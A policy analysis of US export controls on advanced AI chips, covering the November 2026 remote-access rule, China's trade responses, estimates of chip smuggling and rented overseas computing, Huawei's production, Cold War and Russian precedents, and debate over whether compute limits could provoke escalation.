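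The November rule went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in its *News and Updates* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual admission that reflected a dispute within the government. Critics said Lutnick's department had acted too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing to Chinese firms and was under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, had resigned days earlier in a scandal connected with Megaspeed.

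The rule has three main parts.

A data centre outside the United States now needs American permission to rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power from controlled chips. The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's standard score for a chip's computing power. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that this equals roughly 200 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips or 800 of its older H100s.

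That is enough for a small research group, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, often tens of thousands. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would be 25 times the limit. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a job across sites, because BIS counts data centres that share work as one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected start, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those choosing which videos or products to show a customer.

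Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to five more countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report the sales each month. McGuire expects smugglers to move to other countries, but they will have to rebuild their networks.

**Chip fabrication.** Chinese companies that design their own chips often pay a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were meant for data centres, and foundries had several ways to show otherwise. The new rule removes two of those ways for designers that are based in China or have Chinese parent companies, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. McGuire says even a phone maker such as Xiaomi will need a licence to have its most advanced phone chips made at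 TSMC.

The rule has a large gap because Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States. McGuire predicts that their work will move from Malaysia to northern Virginia unless BIS closes the gap, which he thinks it already has the authority to do. That move would preserve China's access to computing for now but make it easier for Washington to cut off. Washington could also still threaten to do so, as in Mayer and colleagues' model.

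The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its controls, and it had supported a bill to give it the missing authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. Beijing therefore has some reason to wait to see whether the rule survives and how strictly BIS enforces it.

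### Threats, a longer truce and robots

China's first response came within a day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went a little further and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", but it also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry also argued that the rule broke the understandings between the two presidents, who were about to meet in Shenzhen.

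Beijing could then have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, told VOA that the new date roughly matches the end of the trade truce on 10 January, and that the licensing system and the ban on sales for military use remain in force (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The United States has also extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

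Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped meet a pledge from a summit in May. By then Huang had returned to Nvidia with Trump's support. Beijing had probably planned the minerals extension before Huang's return, but The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes a former CIA official who thinks the early announcement may have been a message to Trump.

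On 30 November China announced that from 29 December exporters would need licences for advanced humanoid and wheeled robots and some of their parts. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats the new controls as an answer to the limits Washington placed on foreign robots in July. The Ukrainian news site 24tv suggests that they could be a response to the chip rule, which had appeared two weeks before the announcement. The first explanation fits better, because both countries' measures cover robots and Beijing did not link its controls to chips.

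On 1 December the commerce ministry rejected an American warning about the risks of doing business in China. Its long list of complaints included the remote-access rule, telecommunications measures, investment limits and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry did not announce a countermeasure to the remote-access rule. Trade relations were also worsening for other reasons. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the United States had announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if talks collapsed.

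### Which replies were retaliation

| American step | Chinese reply | Delay | Type of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip rules | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | Two months | Legal challenge |
| October 2023: wider chip rules | Graphite licensing | Three days | Probable retaliation |
| December 2024: equipment, memory and 140 listings | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | One day | Retaliation |
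| May 2025: guidance on Huawei chips | Halt to rare earth exports | Same month | Retaliation, then bargaining |
| September 2025: affiliates rule | Broad rare earth controls | Ten days | Retaliation, then bargaining |
| January 2026: H200 sales allowed | Obstruction of purchases | Within days | Relief largely refused |
| May 2026: guidance on overseas subsidiaries | Protest | Four days | No visible countermeasure |
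| November 2026: remote-access rule | Threat, then a longer minerals pause | One day | No visible countermeasure by early December |

China retaliated, or probably did, after four of the seven steps that tightened controls. Mertens estimated the chance of retaliation at about 12 per cent for targets with the largest economies relative to the sender. The comparison is rough because the table leaves out many smaller steps that may have drawn no reply. Still, China is clearly not a typical target, since it has a very large economy and a near-monopoly on some goods the sender needs.

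China often used the same measure first to retaliate and later to bargain. It announced rare earth controls in October 2025 to punish the United States for the affiliates rule, and three weeks later it agreed to suspend them in exchange for the suspension of that rule. Its 2024 minerals ban won no concession from Biden but became part of the deal with Trump. A measure that fails as retaliation can therefore still be useful in later bargaining if the target state has kept it in place.

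In April 2026 Lutnick backed away from a pledge to restore the affiliates rule in November, describing it as part of the balance of the trade agreement. This gives Beijing a reason to treat other American controls as negotiable too.

Beijing may have responded to the remote-access rule without announcing it, because officials can quietly delay licences. American officials complained in early November that rare earth magnets were arriving more slowly than they expected, according to NDTV Profit. Those delays began before the rule, so they can't have been a response to it, but Beijing could use the same method again.

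In this record, Beijing answered the controls with export bans, licensing, investigations, purchasing instructions and diplomatic protests, and none of its replies was military. The record may be incomplete, because official announcements and trade reporting would probably not reveal a cyberattack or covert sabotage, and China may not explain the reasons for a military exercise. Chinese companies also kept some access to advanced computing throughout, so Beijing has not yet had to respond to a complete cutoff.

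### Why Beijing has held back

Beijing's quiet response to the November rule needs explaining, because the rule is arguably more damaging than the affiliates rule, which Beijing answered with sweeping controls in ten days. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except possibly Taiwan.

Xi has political reasons to want calm. A Communist Party congress in 2027 is likely to give him a fourth term, and he is still purging senior officials. He was also due to meet Trump again in December. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing wanted to uphold the presidents' agreement and recognised that American agencies had different practices. Because the Treasury and the Commerce Department had openly disagreed about the rule, Beijing could reasonably hope that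 Trump would soften it.

But the truce has not stopped China from retaliating over other matters. On 5 August 2026 it tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, banned dealings with several American organisations and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. The commerce ministry said it was answering measures by American telecommunications and homeland security officials, and called its response restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The truce seems to affect how Beijing retaliates more than whether it does. In November, however, Beijing apparently did not use even the suitable small measures it had available.

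Beijing may be saving its strongest measures. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai told Bloomberg that China keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure goes further. The short extension of the minerals pause supports this reading, since two months lets Beijing reconsider sooner than a full year would have.

However, Trump claims that the United States will have all the rare earths it needs within ten months. If Beijing believed him, it would have a reason to use its leverage before losing it, much as a declining state may prefer to fight early. But Western refining projects have been slow, so Beijing may doubt his timetable. It may also gain more from making a threat than from carrying it out, because a real shortage would encourage American companies to find other suppliers faster.

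Chinese commentators offer a more confident explanation, which is that domestic industry will make the controls ineffective. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence that its leaders take this view seriously, because it involved a sacrifice. Investors were less certain. The day after the November rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6 per cent at their lowest, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent. Investors apparently expected the rule to help Chinese chip factories and hurt the companies that need chips now.

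Beijing could be confident about the long run and still worry about the next few years. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that Beijing wants to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years. That aim would give it good reason to avoid a confrontation in the meantime, especially if Chinese companies can still rent chips in Virginia.

The next few months should help to distinguish between these explanations. If the truce and Xi's relationship with Trump are holding Beijing back, retaliation becomes more likely if the truce ends on 10 January without a replacement. If Beijing is saving its leverage, it should respond strongly to the next chip restriction even while the truce continues. Mid-February will test its confidence, because foreign data centres without licences will then have to stop serving large Chinese customers.

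## Getting round technology embargoes: the Soviet Union, Russia and China

Beijing can wait partly because Chinese companies have kept getting advanced computing despite the controls. How long this lasts depends on how well they can smuggle, rent, copy or replace what the United States denies them. The Soviet Union spent more than forty years under a Western technology embargo, and Russia has faced one since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Their experience gives some idea of what each method can achieve.

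### The Soviet programme to acquire Western technology

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. Most NATO members belonged, and Japan joined in 1952. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and needed each other's consent to sell sensitive items to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, some much more strictly than others.

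The Soviet state responded with a large secret programme of theft and disguised purchases. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents describing it, which became known as the Farewell papers after his French code name. According to the papers, Soviet ministries listed the Western equipment and documents they wanted. A commission in charge of the arms industry approved the requests, found the money and assigned the work to the KGB, military intelligence and several civilian bodies.

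In a 1985 account of the programme, the US government estimated that Soviet collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents in the late 1970s, and that about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents helped improve Soviet weapons. The government had an interest in making the threat look serious, but the Soviet records that Vetrov copied broadly support its account.

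Once Western governments knew what the Soviet Union was looking for, they could exploit the programme. They expelled many of the officers involved. Gus Weiss, a White House adviser at the time, later wrote that American officials had also arranged for Soviet buyers to receive flawed chips and designs.

Some Western companies helped the Soviet Union for profit. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, sold it large milling machines that could shape very smooth ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. The export papers described simpler machines that CoCom allowed. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the deal to CoCom, and the US Congress later banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years.

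American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, which were harder to track. However, the Soviet navy had begun to launch quieter submarines before it had the machines, and its spies had already warned it that the Americans could easily follow the older ones. The machines probably helped an existing effort.

#### What copying did to Soviet computing

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360, which had gone on sale in the middle of the decade. The choice was reasonable in some ways, because Soviet factories were making many incompatible machines with little software, and a close copy could run programs that IBM and its customers had already written.

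The first Soviet copies of IBM computers appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Engineers who might have developed Soviet designs, some of which were very good, spent years reproducing foreign ones. Copying also became harder as chips became more complex, because engineers could study a stolen chip's design but could not learn from it how to manufacture the chip reliably. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had a few hundred thousand personal computers, while the United States had tens of millions.

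The embargo was only one reason for this gap. Soviet factories had little incentive to please customers, and the state restricted even photocopiers. Still, stolen technology seems to have helped particular weapons much more than the computer industry as a whole.

### Russia's chip supply since 2022

Russia was even less able to replace foreign chips. Its best-known processors, Elbrus and Baikal, were Russian designs that TSMC manufactured in Taiwan, and TSMC stopped supplying them after the invasion. Russia therefore had to keep importing chips, mostly through other countries.

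The routes changed quickly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites customs data showing that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022. It also cites a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months.

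The Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions specialists estimated that the total value of Russia's imports of the goods it most needed for weapons, including chips, was only about 10 per cent below its pre-war level in the first ten months of 2023.

Russia was paying much more for these goods, though. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised prices for export-controlled products by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and 9 per cent for others. If the prices in the Kyiv estimate had also risen by 87 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean Russia was getting about half as many goods (0.90 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). The two studies cover different products and years, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how trade values can understate the effect of controls.

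The Russian government made some of this trade easy. In 2022 it legalised importing many branded goods without the manufacturer's permission, so a Russian company that bought restricted chips through a third country often broke foreign law but not Russian law. Russian intelligence services also ran some purchasing networks.

### How many AI chips smugglers take to China

Investigators could trace foreign chips in Russia partly because Ukrainian soldiers recovered Russian weapons and took them apart. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a similar reason to look for smuggled chips. When they wrote, BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

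In a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They built a statistical model from smuggling cases reported by journalists, including the number of sellers and the size of their orders. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, from which they inferred a total stock of about 100,000. In their median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

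Later estimates convert different chips into H100-equivalents. A chip that can do twice as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The measure ignores differences in memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total computing.

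Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each handles, which gives about 700,000.

The two calculations roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they share some cases. The seller-based method also closely follows Grunewald and Fist's, as does an estimate by ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The three estimates are therefore much less independent than they look.

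Two cases also account for about 90 per cent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents covered by allegations, by Epoch AI's count. One involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal at Nvidia. In the other, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If either case proved much smaller than it appears, the documented total would fall sharply.

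Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, but the customs records alone do not prove that the servers held controlled chips.

Smuggled chips seem to have become harder to get, judging by their price. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States. In October 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Stricter enforcement may explain part of the rise, but Chinese demand for computing has also grown very quickly.

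In findings published in 2026, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a series of prosecutions since early 2025 in which the alleged smugglers typically used front companies and sent chips through third countries. The committee doesn't estimate the total amount of smuggling, but it argues that the cases are becoming larger and more brazen, and that penalties are too small to deter smugglers. More prosecutions could also reflect better enforcement, so the cases alone can't show how fast smuggling has grown.

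### The Megaspeed investigation

Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. It quickly became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000.

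Nobody has publicly established what happened to the other 50,000. They could be in China, in storage or in data centres that Nvidia did not inspect. Epoch AI's estimate includes the possibility that none reached China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents visited the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of customers it would not sell to. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

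In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed but announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's police are conducting their own investigation.

Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries and is its largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

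Megaspeed's main business was renting out computing power, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent controlled chips abroad legally, so Alibaba's role isn't by itself evidence of smuggling.

### Computing rented abroad

Renting became one of China's main sources of advanced computing. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained AI models in Southeast Asian data centres and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. Chinese companies did much of their most demanding work abroad and used domestic chips for simpler tasks.

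The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It estimates that China now has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, including the equivalent of about 1 million that it rents, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026). Southeast Asia supplies about three-quarters of the rented computing, the Syrian news agency SANA (2026) reports.

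Before the November rule, the institute forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing from overseas data centres and get another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit. Rented computing would grow to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 8.8 million.

The institute's smuggling figures are hard to reconcile. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports the institute's estimate that smuggled chips make up a fifth of China's current supply. That would be about 920,000 H100-equivalents, but 7 per cent of the 2027 total would be only about 620,000. A stock of fairly new chips shouldn't shrink that fast, so the two percentages probably use different definitions or come from different versions of the forecast.

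Estimates of how much of China's AI computing is rented also vary widely. In mid-November 2026, ChinaTalk put the share at two-fifths. About a week later, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the share at about a fifth, close to the Institute for Progress's 23 per cent.

Such large changes are possible because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Key American providers own about 16 million H100-equivalents, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* An error of one percentage point in China's share of that capacity would change the estimate by 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than the number of chips that Grunewald and Fist think smugglers took to China in 2024.

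Rented computing matters more than its share of the total suggests, because a larger proportion of it is in clusters big enough to train a leading model. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the computing that Chinese companies can use for such training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Overseas computing at sites linked to Chinese tenants is also unusually easy to find. About 94 per cent of the total that Epoch AI tracks is at three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. Officials can monitor three large data centres much more easily than dozens of small smugglers.

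ChinaTalk estimated how much the November rule could delay the growth of China's most useful computing. In its model, each 10 per cent of rented computing that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so stopping about half would delay China by roughly six months. The actual effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many customers find intermediaries. A consultant told Hindustan Times that intermediaries might be able to lease computing in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

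### Chips made abroad through intermediaries

In the largest known breach of the controls, TSMC made nearly three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for a Chinese design company called Sophgo. The dies ended up with Huawei, which American rules had cut off from TSMC in 2020. The House committee reports that researchers discovered this in 2024 when they found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor.

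Heim estimates in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the dies gave China as much computing power as about a million H100s. This is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. The number of dies is fairly well established, but the amount of working computing power is less certain, because Huawei also had to combine them with scarce high-bandwidth memory.

Chinese companies had stockpiled that memory legally. Heim writes that Washington's December 2024 restrictions on it had leaked in July, which gave buyers about five months to prepare.

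### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Chinese factories are producing many more AI chips than they did before the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. But most of these are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for the chips Nvidia will sell that year. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or about 6 per cent at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

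Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is much higher than that of American officials, who thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Part of the difference may come from what each estimate includes. Epoch AI counts chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC dies and foreign memory, and these are little evidence of what Chinese factories can make on their own.

By Epoch AI's breakdown, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make in 2026 will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, has begun making a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

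Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware places one version of the Ascend between the H100 and the slightly newer H200. The two comparisons may differ because they measure speed at different levels of precision, and the Ascend runs twice as fast when it does less precise calculations. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system.

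SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can with its process for Nvidia's next chips. The House committee cites research from 2025 that found only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's AI chips came off the production line working, compared with 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's.

#### Market share

Chinese chips have nevertheless taken a growing share of the domestic market. Huawei had about a fifth of it in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier. The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Nvidia still accounted for 34 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research company IDC cited by Reuters (2026).

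The Chinese share of the market also rises when foreign chips become unavailable, so a rising share doesn't necessarily mean that China has enough chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies will have up to 3.5 million of their own AI chips in 2026, about 1 million of them made overseas, while demand is well above 5 million.

#### Lithography

SMIC is behind mainly because it can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. China has bought large numbers of these machines, mostly legally. According to the House committee, China's share of ASML's sales of them rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

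China is also trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes reports that a team of former ASML engineers has built one in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. Reuters revealed the project in December 2025 and reported that the prototype could produce the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. Some of the engineers worked under false names.

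A prototype is a long way from a machine that can run reliably in a factory. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to produce advanced lithography machines to succeed only after 2030. But outsiders can see very little of the Shenzhen project, so estimates of when it will succeed are especially uncertain.

### What the state hid and what firms evaded

| Activity | Who organised it | What they hid |
|---|---|---|
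| Soviet technology collection | The state | The whole programme |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg sale | Western firms and Soviet buyers | The type of machine |
| Russian chip imports | Mostly traders, with state help | The final buyer, from foreign suppliers |
| AI chips smuggled to China | Mostly private brokers | The final buyer, from American officials |
| Computing rented abroad | Private firms | Often nothing; mostly legal until November 2026 |
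| TSMC dies for Huawei | Chinese firms | The final buyer, from TSMC |
| Extreme ultraviolet machine | The Chinese state | The project and its staff |

Only the Soviet collection programme and the Shenzhen laboratory are clear cases of concealment by a state. Most of the Chinese cases are evasion by firms, and some Chinese buyers have been open about it.

Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese tenders, contracts and other documents, and found computing projects worth $3.2 billion that involved restricted Nvidia chips. In March 2025 the city government of Wuxi announced that a cluster of H800 chips had begun operating. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* reports that a government prospectus in Jilin province mentioned the H100. These documents don't prove smuggling, since some chips never arrived and companies could legally buy the H800 until late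 2023. But they suggest that local officials saw little need to hide their interest in restricted chips. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is legal within China.

The Chinese government therefore tolerates the trade, and state-owned companies and universities benefit from it, but this does not show that Beijing directs it. The House committee often writes as if "China" were a single actor, and it uses "steal" for both crimes and the use of legal loopholes.

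Companies also hide things for their own reasons. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips and would probably remove technical signs of their use. If this is true, DeepSeek was hiding its evasion of the controls, but it would presumably release the model it was training, which was a commercial product.

### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

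CSIS argues that the controls have mainly accelerated China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing had been trying for years. From 2014 it put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry and aimed to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips domestically by 2025, but it reached only about 30 per cent, partly because Chinese companies preferred better foreign products. The controls made the supply of those products unreliable, which gave companies their own reason to buy from Chinese suppliers.

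The best evidence for this view comes from chipmaking equipment. Chinese suppliers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. CSIS acknowledges that the gains probably came mostly from equipment for older types of chip, and government subsidies and purchasing orders also contributed.

The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would favour Chinese chips whatever Washington did. It also argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American sales would add to China's computing power without displacing much domestic production. Beijing's obstruction of H200 purchases supports the first claim but fits the second less well, since Beijing apparently thought imports would hurt its own chipmakers.

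Beijing's plans also suggest that looser controls would not end its effort. The Russian news site The Insider (2026) reports that Beijing is considering a $295 billion network of data centres that would use at least 80 per cent domestic technology, although the plan is at an early stage. After four years of controls, Chinese leaders have good reason to think that any American concession could be temporary.

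Those who think the controls do China lasting harm point to the gap in computing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its total output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. According to SANA, the Institute for Progress forecasts that the United States will add more than 50 times as much computing as China's own factories in 2027.

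The gap between AI models is much smaller. The institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training AI as China, but that China's best models are only about six and a half months behind. One explanation is that Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. They have also learned to use computing more efficiently. Heim argues that a shortage of chips doesn't stop a country from making one excellent model, but does limit how many it can develop and how many people can use them.

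China also got round the controls on a large scale while its models stayed close to American ones. Smuggled chips, rented chips and the TSMC dies together probably gave it more computing power than its own factories did. The small gap between models is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the United States enforced the controls well.

There are early signs that stricter limits would hurt. Tencent's president has said that training of its models will slow. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with the AI company Moonshot who said that the time between its major models could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Another developer, Zhipu, missed a planned November release, but the new rule probably wasn't the cause, since it had only just taken effect and existing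 data centres have until February to get licences.

The two sides partly measure different things. CSIS mainly looks at how much of China's demand for AI chips Chinese companies can meet, while supporters of the controls compare China's total computing power with that of the United States. By 2028 China could buy nearly all its AI chips from domestic companies and still have far less computing power than the United States.

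The Soviet Union also made most of its own computers and fell further behind. But China has a much larger civilian market and private companies that compete for customers, so its substitutes are more likely to improve. If they become good enough to replace imports, the United States will have little left to deny China. That may take until the 2030s for the most advanced chips, and much less time for older ones.

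## Whether limits on AI computing could lead to force or hidden projects

Beijing has so far answered chip controls with trade measures, and Chinese companies have kept enough computing to stay within several months of American developers. Tighter limits could take away much of that computing years before Chinese factories can replace it. Some analysts fear that Beijing would then use force to stop the United States from pulling further ahead. It might also build advanced AI in secret.

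### The argument for escalation

The argument that limits on computing could lead to force has five premises:

1. Computing power largely decides how capable a country's AI is.
2. Advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals.
3. Restrictions on computing would make the leader's advantage permanent.
4. The restricted country could close the gap by force.
5. No credible bargain would protect it instead.

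If all five premises were true, the restricted country would be in much the same position as the weakening state in Fearon's model of preventive war. Its leaders would have a similar reason to attack if they merely believed the premises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that a government might take extreme action to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that turns out to be technically impossible.

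### How much depends on computing

Recent evidence from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, weakens the simplest version of the first premise. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing this training used, and that training computing tracks progress at the frontier less closely than they expected.

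But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, and the tests run on chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a simple model combines the two inputs:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this model, a developer that lost half its research computing and kept the same staff would progress at 0.5^0.45, or about 73 per cent, of its earlier speed. A developer with a sixteenth of a rival's computing and equally good staff would progress at about 29 per cent of the rival's speed. Offsetting the loss of half its computing would take a developer about 76 per cent more labour, and if AI systems supplied that labour, they would also need chips.

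The exponents are assumptions, and evidence on what speeds up AI research is limited. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic probably expanded its research computing at the same time. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

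Limits on computing would therefore probably slow a country's research more than they would stop it from training any particular model.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible. The leading country would have to be confident that retaliation could not do it unacceptable harm, which is very hard to achieve against a nuclear power. A rival with 600 warheads would still have six after a surprise attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them.

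Smaller advantages, such as better cyberattacks, could still matter in a crisis. But a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that a modest loss of power would rarely justify starting one. The case for escalation is much stronger if leaders think their country's survival is at stake.

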